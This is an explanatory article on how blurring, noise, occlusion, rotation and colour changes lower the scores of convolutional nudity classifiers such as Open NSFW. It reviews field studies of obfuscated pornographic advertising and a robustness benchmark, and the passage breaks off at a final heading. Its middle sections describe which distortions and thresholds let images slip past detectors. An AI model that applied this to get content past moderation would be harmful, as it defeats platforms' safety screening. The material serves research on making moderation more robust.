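# How image obfuscation defeats convolutional content-moderation classifiers, and what inspecting their layers can explain

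## How a convolutional classifier screens an image

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Online platforms run classifiers on uploaded pictures to find those that break their rules on pornography, violence and the like. Some uploaders try to evade detection by blurring their pictures, adding noise or removing the colour. If this works, a person can still understand the picture, but the classifier's score falls below the level at which the platform would act. Why the score falls depends on what the classifier computes. Much of the research on this problem concerns convolutional neural networks. These are long chains of simple arithmetic steps, most of which slide small grids of numbers across the image.

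Before convolutional networks, programmers wrote the screening rules by hand. Compton's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* describes a program from the mid-1990s that searched for large skin-coloured areas and then tried to assemble long, thin pieces of them into limbs. Its developers reported that it found 52% of 138 pictures of naked people. A convolutional network is instead trained on labelled images. The training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

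### Yahoo's Open NSFW model

Open NSFW (for "not suitable for work") is a convenient network to follow because Yahoo published its full design and trained weights. Yahoo released it in 2016, although *Stealthy Porn*, a study of obfuscated advertising images by Yuan, Tang and colleagues, gives 2017. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, records that Yahoo created the repository in August 2016, and The Register (2016) reported on the release on 30 September of that year.

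According to the notes in Yahoo's *open nsfw* repository, Yahoo first trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and then on images that editors had labelled as suitable or unsuitable for work. Yahoo did not release the labelled images. The model covers only pornographic pictures, and excludes sketches, cartoons, text and graphic violence, so failing to flag a violent photograph does not count as evasion.

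### One image, step by step

The network accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. *Open-NSFW 2*, the developer bhky's port of the model to newer software, lists the steps that prepare a picture for it. The program resizes the picture to 256 by 256, saves it as a JPEG and reloads it, crops it to the centre, and subtracts from each colour its average over the training images. bhky calls the JPEG step mysterious but reports that it makes a difference, so the score depends partly on a change that a viewer would hardly notice.

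**Convolution** comes first. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 7 by 7 for each of the three colours, and the layer slides it over the image two pixels at a time. At every stop the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products:

$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=0}^{6}\sum_{v=0}^{6} w_k(c,u,v)\; x(c,\,2i+u-3,\,2j+v-3)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ the colour, $w_k$ the weights of filter $k$ and $b_k$ a learned constant. The factor 2 is the step length, and the $-3$ accounts for the three zeros that the layer adds along each side of the image. One filter's output within a layer is called a channel. The channel's grid of values for a given image is its feature map, which is 112 by 112 in this layer, and each value in the grid is an activation.

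A simple one-dimensional example shows how a filter can detect an edge. The filter has weights −1, 0, +1 and moves one pixel at a time along a row with brightness values 20, 20, 20, 200, 200, 200. Its outputs are 0, 180, 180, 0. They are zero where the brightness is constant and large at the edge. An edge running from bright to dark would give −180.

The first layer of Open NSFW has 64 such filters, according to the model's architecture file. Herkt (2024), in *Replace NSFW detector implementation*, deleted that file from the code of a file-hosting program, but it is still readable in the change history. Yahoo describes the network as a standard 50-layer design with half the filters in each layer, but the halving evidently did not apply to the first layer. An ordinary version of the design, which the user ashutoshsatapathy1990 posted on GitHub, also has 64 filters there.

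**Normalisation** follows. It puts each channel on a common scale:

$$y = \gamma_k\,\frac{z-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta_k$$

The mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ summarise the channel's values in training, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Open NSFW uses the stored mean and variance instead of recomputing them for each image, so distorting a picture can change its normalised values. Suppose the toy channel has a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 60, with $\gamma_k=1$ and $\beta_k=0$. The edge value of 180 becomes 3. If someone halves the picture's contrast, the edge value falls to 90 and the normalised value to 1.5, because the divisor is still 60. A network that recomputed the standard deviation for each image would divide by about 30 and get 3 again.

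**Rectification** replaces every negative value with zero: $r=\max(0,y)$. The dark-to-bright edge keeps its value of 3, while the bright-to-dark edge goes from −3 to 0 and is lost from this channel, though another filter may detect it. Without a step of this kind, the stacked convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and adding layers would not let the network compute anything more.

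**Max pooling** then shrinks the maps to 56 by 56 values per channel. It takes the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, moving two positions at a time. A small shift in the position of an edge often doesn't change the result, but a single anomalous activation survives if it is the largest in its neighbourhood.

The rest of the network is a stack of sixteen residual blocks. Each one passes its input through three further convolutions (1 by 1, 3 by 3, 1 by 1, with normalisation after each), adds the result to the input, and rectifies the sum:

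$$x_{\text{out}}=\max\bigl(0,\;S(x)+F(x)\bigr)$$

$F$ stands for the three convolutions. $S$ is usually the input itself, but at the start of each stage, where the number of channels changes, it is a 1-by-1 convolution that makes the shapes match. Because of the addition, a block only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The addition also gives an error in an early feature map a short route to the late layers.

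| Step | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Residual stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 128 |
| Residual stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| Residual stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| Residual stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Final layer | none | 2 |

The grids get coarser and the channels more numerous in later layers. An activation in the first layer depends on a patch 7 pixels wide and responds only to edges and colours. In the last stage the patch is wider than the whole image, so an activation there can respond to the arrangement of a body. The first layer holds only 9,408 filter weights, out of the 5,944,514 parameters that Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* page lists for the network, but everything later depends on its output.

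At the end, average pooling reduces each of the 1,024 feature maps to its mean. The final layer forms two weighted sums of those means, $a_0$ for "safe" and $a_1$ for "unsafe", and a function called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_0}+e^{a_1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1-a_0)}}$$

A distortion can alter the values in all fifty layers, but it affects the decision only by changing the difference $a_1-a_0$. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4. For an image that scores 0.99, the difference is 4.6 and has to shrink by 3.2 for the score to fall to 0.8. For an image that scores 0.85, it has to shrink by only 0.35. A mild distortion can therefore change the decision for some images but not others.

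### The threshold

The operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold, the score above which the system treats an image as violating. Yahoo considers scores below 0.2 probably safe and scores above 0.8 very probably unsafe, and leaves the range between to the operator. It advises operators to collect test images that fit their own definition of a violation, plot the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms at every threshold (an ROC curve), and choose a point on that curve.

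The trade looks like this for an invented test set of 100 violating and 900 permitted images:

| Threshold | Violating, flagged | Violating, missed | Permitted, flagged | Permitted, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 27 | 873 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

As the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the detection rate, which is the share of violating images that the classifier flags, drops from 96% to 70%. False alarms drop from 10% of permitted images to 1%. Violations are much rarer in real uploads than in a test set, so false alarms can far outnumber the violations caught. If one upload in a thousand breaks the rules, then among a million uploads the 0.2 threshold catches 960 violations and flags 99,900 permitted images, while the 0.8 threshold catches 700 and flags 9,990. An operator with a limited number of human reviewers therefore has good reason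 to set the threshold high, but this makes it easier for a distorted image to escape detection. For example, a violating image whose score falls from 0.93 to 0.65 after blurring would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

Any figure for lost detection therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular threshold. The unsafe-to-safe rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of originally flagged images that the classifier no longer flags after they are altered. Suppose a blur stops the classifier from flagging 21 of the 70 images it flagged at the 0.8 threshold and has no other effect. Those 21 images give an unsafe-to-safe rate of 30% and lower the detection rate by 21 percentage points, from 70% to 49%.

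Thresholds do not carry over between models either. When Herkt swapped Open NSFW for a newer classifier, the default threshold in the code rose from 0.608 to 0.92. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on image filters, uses 0.8 for one of the detectors it compares and 0.5 for another.

### Obfuscation and optimised perturbation

An obfuscation is a visible change to an image that leaves its content clear to people but may hide it from a classifier. An optimised perturbation is a change, usually too small to notice, that someone computes to alter a particular network's output. Both can push the same score below the same threshold, but the person making the change faces different limits in each case.

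An obfuscation can distort an image only as far as viewers can still understand it. Yuan and colleagues point out that the people who post such images want the content to reach an audience without being detected, and do not care if the distortion is visible. The pixel values can therefore change enormously. Inverting the colours, for example, turns a brightness of 30 into 225 and alters nearly every pixel in a similar way, but leaves the outlines where they were.

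An optimised perturbation must be too small for people to notice. Its maker usually limits the change to a few brightness levels per pixel, then searches within that limit for the pattern that lowers the score most, typically using gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. Unlike obfuscation, this search requires the network itself or a good stand-in for it.

The line between adversarial perturbation and obfuscation is not perfectly sharp, since one can also compute a large, visible change against a particular network. In an experiment, a cap on pixel changes reasonably guarantees that a perturbation stays hidden, but it doesn't test whether people can still understand a blurred or inverted picture. A study of obfuscation has to establish that another way, or it may count an image that people can no longer understand as a successful evasion.

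### Where convolutional classifiers remain

Yahoo has archived the Open NSFW repository, and bhky describes the original model as discontinued. The trained weights are still available through ports like bhky's, but that doesn't show that any platform runs the model.

Convolutional networks in general have stayed in use longer. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still described mainstream methods for detecting such images as centred on them, though its examples are academic detectors, not the systems of named platforms. Two other papers include convolutional tools with narrow jobs. *CompAgent* (2025) lists NudeNet, an open nudity detector, and the baselines in *SafeVision* include detectors for weapons and for violent scenes.

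Open models for general screening of single images are now largely vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other through learned weightings, whereas a convolution starts from small neighbourhoods. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on child safety filters, compares four open models that work from the image alone: three vision transformers and NudeNet. Two of the transformers have about 85 million parameters each, roughly fourteen times as many as Open NSFW. One paper's choice of baselines is a small sample, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

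The larger change is towards multimodal models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and can apply a rule written in words. *Xuanwu* (2026) presents one for industrial moderation that receives the definition of a category and answers yes or no. In *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), however, Wang, Shi and colleagues at TikTok judged a multimodal model too expensive to run on hundreds of millions of new videos a day, so they put a cheap filter in front of it. The filter removes 97.5% of the traffic, and the combined system costs 1.5% as much as running the model on every video. A small convolutional classifier could serve as the filter, since Wang and colleagues say that a classification model would work, but they chose to compare each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones.

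Newer models that combine vision and language are not better in every respect. Bao and colleagues found that they overlook small details in a picture, and that their safety training sometimes makes them refuse to judge images that a moderator needs judged.

There is little public evidence about which models the big commercial services run. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from task-specific classifiers to services built on large general models, and reports tests of three commercial services. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on GPT-4o, a multimodal model. Amazon and Google disclose too little for an outsider to tell whether theirs still use convolutional layers.

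## Obfuscated images found on social media

Most of what outsiders know about obfuscated uploads comes from images that Yuan and colleagues collected on two Chinese platforms in 2018 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They looked for pornographic photographs that carried an advertiser's contact details, such as a web address, chat account or QR code, and still got past automatic screening. Most of the advertisers were selling pornographic videos, websites or apps, and some were promoting gambling or drugs.

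### The collection

Baidu Tieba is a large discussion forum divided into boards. The researchers' crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, went through the 63 most active boards from 15 March to 15 July 2018. It repeatedly checked the 150 latest posts on each board because pornographic pictures there did not stay up long. On Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, advertisers preferred to post in the comments under popular accounts. The crawler collected images there from comments on microblogs with more than 10,000 followers, between 1 July and 25 August.

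| Platform | Images collected | Obfuscated promotional images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Tieba | 3,813,888 | 3,395 | 0.09% |
| Sina Weibo | 228,810 | 958 | 0.42% |
| Both | 4,042,698 | 4,353 | 0.11% |

That is about one image in 930. In the slides for their conference talk, Yuan and colleagues still call such images prevalent. Counting by post supports them better, since 5,060 of the 648,621 Tieba posts, or one in 128, had attracted at least one such image. Counting only different images also understates how often users came across them. One picture appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 accounts on 48 boards. But the crawler visited the busiest parts of both platforms, where an advertiser reaches the most people, so the rates were probably lower elsewhere.

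### How Malèna finds them

Four million images are too many to sort by hand, so Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Malèna to do it. Malèna relies on two constraints the advertiser faces. The picture has to include a way to contact the advertiser, and it has to keep some sexual appeal, so at least part of the explicit content must stay fairly clear.

1. Malèna works out each file's true format and splits animations into frames. If consecutive frames look alike, it keeps only the first one. If they differ, as in a slide show, it keeps them all.
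2. It looks for text or a QR code and drops any image that has neither. For text it uses PixelLink, a neural network that marks the pixels belonging to letters and joins them up. Some advertisers had altered their QR codes so that common scanners failed and only the one in the WeChat app could read them. Malèna therefore doesn't try to decode them. It looks for three similar squares or circles at the corners of a right-angled triangle, with a fourth shape near the remaining corner.
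3. It locates people with Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each object it recognises and marks which pixels inside the box belong to the object. That marking is called a mask.
4. It crops each person's box out of the picture and passes it, with the mask, to a classifier trained to recognise explicit content. The classifier is a ResNet-50, the full-width version of the 50-layer design behind Open NSFW. It takes four grids of numbers (three colours and the mask), so each filter in its first layer needs a fourth set of weights. If it judges any one region explicit, the whole image becomes a candidate.
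5. It runs the candidate through four existing detectors: Open NSFW and commercial services from Google, Baidu and Clarifai. The image counts as a find only if at least one of them misses it.

Classifying an image region by region limits what a distortion can do. Open NSFW averages its last feature maps over the whole picture, so noise or an overlay in the background can change the score. Malèna's crop discards everything outside the box, and its mask marks which of the remaining pixels belong to the body. An advertiser would have to distort every explicit region to evade Malèna. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of Malèna's success to the mask, but the comparison they report varies the training images, not the mask.

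The classifier was trained on 85,000 pornographic pictures and a set of permitted ones. When the permitted set held only photographs of celebrities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.64. This area is the chance that the model scores a random violating image above a random permitted one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The area rose to 0.72 when the researchers added women in casual clothes, and to 0.94 when they added athletes and pictures of single body parts or garments. These last additions trained the classifier not to treat a lot of bare skin as enough to make a picture pornographic.

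### How far to trust the count

To test the whole program, Yuan and colleagues labelled 500 images by hand, half of them obfuscated promotional pictures. Malèna flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, for a precision of 91%. It caught 212 of the 250 obfuscated pictures, for a recall, or detection rate, of 85%. Of the 38 it missed, 26 never reached the explicit-content check because PixelLink found no text on them. The 21 false alarms were eight pictures of women, six comic-book images, four pictures of athletes and three photographs of hands or feet.

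The 91% cannot be applied to the four million images. In the test, Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of 250 permitted pictures, or 8.4%. At that rate, the crawl would have produced about 340,000 false alarms, but Malèna's finds totaled only 4,353. So either the permitted pictures in the test were much harder to classify than ordinary uploads, although the paper describes them as a random sample, or the researchers removed a great many errors by hand. They write that they inspected all the images they found, and the paper's introduction calls the finds confirmed, but they give no count of errors, so the number of mistakes among the 4,353 is unknown.

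Requiring contact details also narrows the count. Yuan and colleagues adopted this requirement after collecting 250 examples from Tieba by hand and finding contact details on every one. An obfuscated picture had little chance of being counted if it was posted for a purpose other than advertising or if it showed no visible person. The program also does not check for violence.

### Seven kinds of obfuscation

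Yuan and colleagues sorted the distortions into seven kinds:

| Obfuscation | What changes in the picture | Images | Share of 4,353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random variation added to the pixels | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion | An object such as a sticker covers the most explicit part | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | The picture is turned | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | Each pixel's colour spreads into its neighbours | 829 | 19.0% |
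| Colour change | Greyscale, a single tint or shifted hues | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture | A surface such as brick or leather shows through | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency | The picture becomes see-through, usually over another one | 46 | 1.1% |

All seven kinds of change are visible to the naked eye, and the researchers found no optimised perturbations among the images. The shares add up to 135% because an advertiser can apply several changes to one picture. According to the paper, 816 images combined at least three kinds. That is 18.7% of the total, not 19.8% as printed. The paper's figure of 1.0% for transparency should be 1.1%.

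The label counts contain a larger oddity. The table lists a total of 5,897 labels. The 816 images with three or more kinds account for at least 2,448 of them, which leaves no more than 3,449 labels for the other 3,537 images. At least 88 images must therefore show none of the seven kinds, plus one more for each image that combines exactly two. The researchers may have used finer categories than the table's when they counted combinations. But some of the images may have been undistorted, because no step in Malèna checks for distortion. Malèna would count an undistorted pornographic advertisement as a find if one of the four detectors missed it.

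The shares also reflect the habits of a small number of advertisers. Yuan and colleagues grouped images that shared contact details or the same explicit picture. The three largest groups contained 1,325, 786 and 347 images, together 56% of the total. In the largest group, 1,238 images were versions of a single picture that its distributors had covered with noise, blurred, partly hidden, made transparent or turned grey. These versions make up 28% of the sample, so the shares in the table depend heavily on which distortions those distributors chose.

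Platforms can also block an image by comparing it with a stored list of known images. A new distortion might defeat that comparison too, which may also explain why one picture appeared in so many versions. Some of these changes may therefore have had little to do with classifiers.

### What the detection figures measure

Open NSFW flagged 1,728 of the 4,353 images, or 39.7%. The three commercial services flagged between 1,242 and 1,546, or 28.5% to 35.5%. (One of them flagged 1,310, which is 30.1%, not the 30.9% printed in the paper.) All four missed the same 35.6% of the images, roughly 1,550.

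All four detectors missed the same image far more often than the 19% or so expected if each had missed images independently. A distortion that works on one detector may tend to work on the others, or some of the pictures may have been only mildly explicit, so that all four passed them for reasons unrelated to distortion. Yuan and colleagues had no clean originals to compare with the distorted pictures, so they couldn't separate these explanations or calculate an unsafe-to-safe rate. To examine the effect of distortion directly, they had to distort 250 clean pictures themselves.

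It would be a mistake to read 28% to 40% as the detection rate for obfuscated images in general. An image entered the sample only if at least one detector had missed it, so the detectors' shared successes are absent by design. Suppose Malèna recognises $N$ obfuscated images as explicit, a given detector catches $D$ of them, and all four detectors catch $A$. After Malèna discards those $A$ images, the detector's apparent rate is

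$$\text{apparent rate}=\frac{D-A}{N-A}$$

In an invented example with 10,000 obfuscated images, all four detectors catch the same 6,000, and one detector catches 7,600 in total. Its true detection rate is 76%. Excluding the images that all four caught leaves 4,000, of which this detector caught 1,600, so its apparent rate is 40%. The true rate can never be lower than the apparent one, but how much higher it is depends on $A$, which the paper does not report. The figure of 35.6% for images that evaded all four detectors is also too high, because its denominator omits the images that all four caught.

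Two other kinds of selection affect the figures. The crawler could not collect pictures that a platform had blocked at upload, which removes more of the easy cases and makes detectors look worse. The sample also lacks pictures too distorted for Malèna to recognise. The other detectors would probably have missed many of these too, so leaving them out makes those detectors look better. The published counts don't show which effect is larger.

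The figures also cover only detectors tested on their own, and platforms have other means of enforcement. Baidu's commercial service flagged 1,546 of the images. Only 958 images in the whole sample came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged ones came from Tieba, which Baidu runs. It is unknown whether Tieba was using the service at the time, or at what threshold, and moderators may have deleted the images soon after the crawler saved them. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted them.

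### Other platforms and later years

Yuan and colleagues warn that data from two Chinese platforms cannot show whether the problem is regional or global. They ran a smaller check on Twitter and found 6 obfuscated images among 80,000 from popular tweets. That is 0.0075%, about a fourteenth of the rate in the main collection, though six images are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. They attribute the difference to Chinese rules that forbid explicit content outright, so platforms keep removing it and advertisers have more reason to disguise it. This is plausible, and it would mean that obfuscation becomes more common wherever enforcement gets stricter, but one comparison between countries is weak evidence for that.

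Attackers have also used obfuscated images against Google's image classifiers, according to Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023). In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, they built a set of artificial distortions that they said resembled ones they had seen in these attacks. Several of the researchers worked on Google's advertising-safety team, so they were well placed to know, but they published no counts of the attacks. They also write that such manipulation happens daily and at scale on modern platforms, but they cite the 2019 paper by Yuan and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence of how common the manipulation is.

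Field reports exist for 2025 and 2026, but apparently nobody has repeated the count. The most direct report concerns advertisements for "nudifier" services, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes four networks of Facebook pages that ran such advertisements between August 2025 and March 2026. The advertisements typically showed women with emojis, black boxes or blur over the picture, next to suggestive but vague wording. Patane concludes that the services had changed the style of their advertisements to avoid moderation, and notes that Meta described the same tactic in a March 2026 threat report.

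The covering and blurring look like two of the distortions from 2018 but may serve a different purpose. Patane reads them as a signal to viewers that the picture is censored. If a black box hides the explicit part from people as well, the picture may not break a rule on nudity, in which case a classifier that passes it has made no error. The offence would then be what the advertisement sells. Patane did not count the distorted images or run them through a detector, so the report shows that advertisers still use these techniques but not how well they work.

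Hello Group, the Chinese social-networking company behind *Xuanwu*, lists heavily distorted pictures that steer users to other services among the problems its moderation model has to handle. It trained the model on 257,000 examples of adversarial spam, but some were synthetic, so that number is weak evidence about real uploads. The company's main result on such material is that the model found 82.8% of the rule-breaking text in a difficult test set. This measures how well the model detects such text, not how often users upload distorted pictures.

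Illicit advertising is not confined to China. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting it, cites a study that identified millions of such posts on Twitter, including some advertising pornography. But these posts do not necessarily contain a distorted image, or any image at all, so they cannot be compared with the six pictures from the earlier Twitter check.

The newest large set of measurements comes from a 2026 laboratory study, in which Alecci and colleagues distorted images from existing research datasets in seven ways and submitted them to commercial services. Three of the seven distortions alter only colour, a type of change that Yuan and colleagues recorded in just 3.7% of their images. The other four are forms of blur and noise. None covers part of the picture or rotates it, although occlusion and rotation were the second and third most common distortions in the 2018 collection.

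## How far detection falls in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers distort clean pictures in known ways and compare a classifier's output before and after. Yuan and colleagues ran one in addition to collecting real uploads. They applied noise, blur, transparency, rotation and colour changes, each at four settings, to 250 undistorted pictures from the pornographic set they had used to train Malèna. They then ran all 5,250 images, including the originals, through Open NSFW and one commercial service. They did not test texture or occlusion, although occlusion appeared in 35% of the images from social media.

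### Five distortions in four settings

Both detectors responded to a given distortion in much the same way:

| Distortion | Order of the settings | What happened to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Weak to strong | Fell at the weakest setting, then levelled off |
| Blur, transparency | Weak to strong | Fell gradually, with most of the loss at the strong settings |
| Rotation | Oblique and right angles in turn | Fell at oblique angles, recovered at right angles |
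| Colour change | Grey, blue, green, red | Lowest for green, highest for red |

Neither detector was more robust throughout. One coped better with blur and transparency, the other with noise.

Some of these patterns depend on which settings the researchers chose. For example, the four noise levels are close together: measured by standard deviation, the strongest is only 37% stronger than the weakest. The step from the clean picture to the weakest noise is seven to nine times as large as any later step. Even if the score fell in exact proportion to the noise, it would drop sharply at the first level and then change much less between levels.

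Measurements at weaker noise levels support this reading. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, measures how noise affects NudeNet. The detector's confidence was 0.77 without noise and 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 at three evenly spaced levels, all apparently weaker than the weakest noise in the 2019 test. Each drop was larger than the last. NudeNet is a different detector, but the result suggests that the 2019 test began at a noise level that already caused much of the damage.

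The colour settings can't be ranked by strength, so only the comparison between tints is informative. Yuan and colleagues infer from this comparison that both detectors rely on colour, probably skin colour. For rotation, they suggest that the detectors' training sets contained few pictures turned at oblique angles. But the test doesn't separate the effect of orientation from the other changes an oblique turn makes. A right-angle turn only rearranges the pixels, whereas an oblique one requires computing new pixel values and either cropping the corners or leaving empty ones.

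The paper plots scores, so it doesn't show what share of unsafe pictures the classifier came to label safe. An average score can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 because every picture loses a little, and all of them would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.8. It can also fall that far because one picture in ten loses its whole score and is missed. Yuan and colleagues also did not report asking viewers whether they could still make out the distorted pictures.

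### A benchmark of 22 obfuscations

In 2023, Stimberg and colleagues built a much broader test by distorting ImageNet photographs in 22 ways. Because the photographs show animals, vehicles and household objects rather than violations, the researchers could compare dozens of existing models and publish the distorted pictures for anyone to use. But the benchmark measures how well a model recognises objects, and a moderation classifier may respond differently.

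The obfuscations fall into five loose groups: colour changes, geometric transformations, compositions that place the picture inside another one, overlays, and machine-learning effects such as redrawing the picture in the style of a painting. Developers may train on nineteen of them. Stimberg and colleagues reserved the other three for testing, to find out how a model handles distortions that were absent from its training:

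- *ColorPatternOverlay* turns the picture grey and covers it with a coloured, slightly transparent pattern.
- *LowContrastTriangles* divides the picture into three areas along the edges of triangles and lowers the contrast by a different amount in each.
- *PerspectiveComposition* fits the picture into a photograph of something else, for example onto a phone screen seen at an angle.

The researchers set the strength of each obfuscation by searching for the settings at which Big Transfer, a large ResNet-type convolutional network, made the most errors. They then looked at 50 distorted examples and chose milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable. The final benchmark draws its settings at random from a range around the chosen ones, so that a model cannot learn one fixed distortion.

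More than a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and even people would struggle to tell the breeds apart in a heavily distorted picture. The benchmark therefore merges 207 categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and clock. The score for a broad class $C$ is the mean of the probabilities $p_j$ that the model assigns to its member categories:

$$P_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}p_j(x)$$

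The class with the highest score is the model's answer, $\hat y(x)$. An image counts as correct only if the answer is right under all three held-out obfuscations, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$. The main result, worst-case accuracy, is

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{C}\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i:\,y_i=C}\;\prod_{k=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(T_k(x_i))=C\bigr]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, $n_C$ is the number of test images in class $C$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

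The product is a severe measure because it represents an uploader who tries all three obfuscations and needs only one to work. A model that scores 80% under each obfuscation has a worst-case accuracy of 80% if it fails on the same images every time, 51% if its failures are independent, and 40% if they never overlap.

The formula also gives every class equal weight. More than half of the test images show dogs, so a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53% in a plain count of images, but only about 6% with equal weights. The best version of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, scores 55.5% with equal weights but 28.8% in a plain count, probably because it does badly on one of the largest classes.

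### Architecture, size and pretraining

Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 models (33 according to the abstract) without training them on the obfuscations. Current models sort clean pictures into the 16 classes almost perfectly, but the highest worst-case accuracy was about 62%, achieved by the vision transformer ViT-B8.

Some of the missing 38 points may come from pictures that nobody could recognise. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers combined models and counted an answer as correct if any of them got it right. ViT-B8 and the best CLIP model together reached 80.4%. The best models from five families reached 86.9%, and all 38 models reached 95.1%, though the researchers consider the last figure too generous because, with enough models, some will be right by luck. They conclude that a single model could realistically exceed 80%. They did not test people, so human accuracy on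 these pictures is unknown. When they inspected the pictures themselves, they allowed up to 4% of examples to be unrecognisable under each obfuscation, so as many as 12% of images could be affected across the three obfuscations.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family. Models that did better on ordinary ImageNet pictures also tended to do better on the obfuscated ones. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt beat the older ResNet and Big Transfer networks. But ConvNeXt is convolutional too, and its largest version beat ViT-B8 on 8 of the 22 obfuscations, once by nearly nine percentage points. The results therefore don't show that convolution itself is the weakness.

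Pretraining also complicates the comparison. The transformers and most of the ConvNeXt models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of pictures. Pretraining on it made Big Transfer more accurate under every obfuscation but had mixed effects on ConvNeXt. It made little difference when Stimberg and colleagues trained their own transformers with and without it.

The researchers tuned the obfuscation strengths to make a convolutional network fail, which may also have favoured the transformers. A transformer that was no more robust overall, but failed at different settings, would score better on such a test. The size of this effect is unknown, and measuring it would require a version of the benchmark with strengths tuned against a transformer. The choice of held-out obfuscations is less of a concern, because the three they used were among the hardest of all 1,540 possible trios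 for every model family, including the transformers, except CLIP.

Worst-case accuracy rises to as much as 87.6% if the true class only has to be among a model's five highest-scoring classes out of 16. But a moderation system that acted on all five would raise many false alarms, as it would if its threshold were lowered.

The errors are often systematic. One ResNet classified many pictures as clocks after a perspective transformation had placed them on a black background, and many as elephants after the researchers had redrawn them in textures, some of which were grey. In moderation, a distortion that pushes pictures towards a prohibited category causes more false alarms rather than more evasion.

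### Training on distorted pictures

Developers often use augmentation, which alters training pictures at random to make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Stimberg and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with each of seven augmentation methods, using no obfuscated images. All seven raised worst-case accuracy, but only MixUp, which blends two training pictures, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, improved results under all three held-out obfuscations. MixUp helped most.

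These gains tended to be largest where the augmentation resembled the obfuscation. MixUp worked best on pictures covered with icons, text or another image, and CutMix on pictures set inside other pictures. AugMix, which works well against ordinary camera faults such as blur, helped considerably with lowered contrast but not with *PerspectiveComposition*.

As a possible remedy, the researchers trained models on the obfuscations themselves. Half of the training pictures were clean, and the other half were divided equally among the 19 permitted obfuscations. Even small ResNets then became highly accurate on those 19, and a vision transformer exceeded 90% on every one. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose slightly.

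Much less of this improvement carried over to the held-out obfuscations. On these, a 200-layer ResNet trained on all 19 training obfuscations did clearly worse than the larger Big Transfer, ConvNeXt and transformer models that had never trained on an obfuscated image. Training helped the transformer with *ColorPatternOverlay* and *LowContrastTriangles*, but not significantly with *PerspectiveComposition*.

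When the researchers added more kinds of distortion to the training set, accuracy on the held-out obfuscations jumped if the new one resembled them and otherwise stayed mostly flat. Training on pictures pasted onto unrelated photographs raised accuracy by more than 30 points on pictures pasted onto blurred copies of themselves, but the reverse raised it by less than 10. Training on the other 18 obfuscations hardly improved a ResNet's accuracy on pictures covered in icons.

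Stimberg and colleagues also tried four algorithms designed for distribution shift. Three received labels identifying the obfuscation applied to each training picture, but none of the four did significantly better than ordinary training. Taken together, these results mean that retraining on known evasions is worthwhile for an operator but gives limited protection against new ones.

Adversarial training, which adds optimised perturbations to the training pictures, lowered accuracy on the held-out obfuscations. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, whereas the obfuscations often change a picture drastically. But when the rest of the training set was clean, adversarial training improved accuracy on seven of the other 19 obfuscations, including halftone patterns and overlaid text. Still, developers cannot assume that training a model to resist invisible changes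 will also protect it against visible obfuscations.

### Open moderation classifiers

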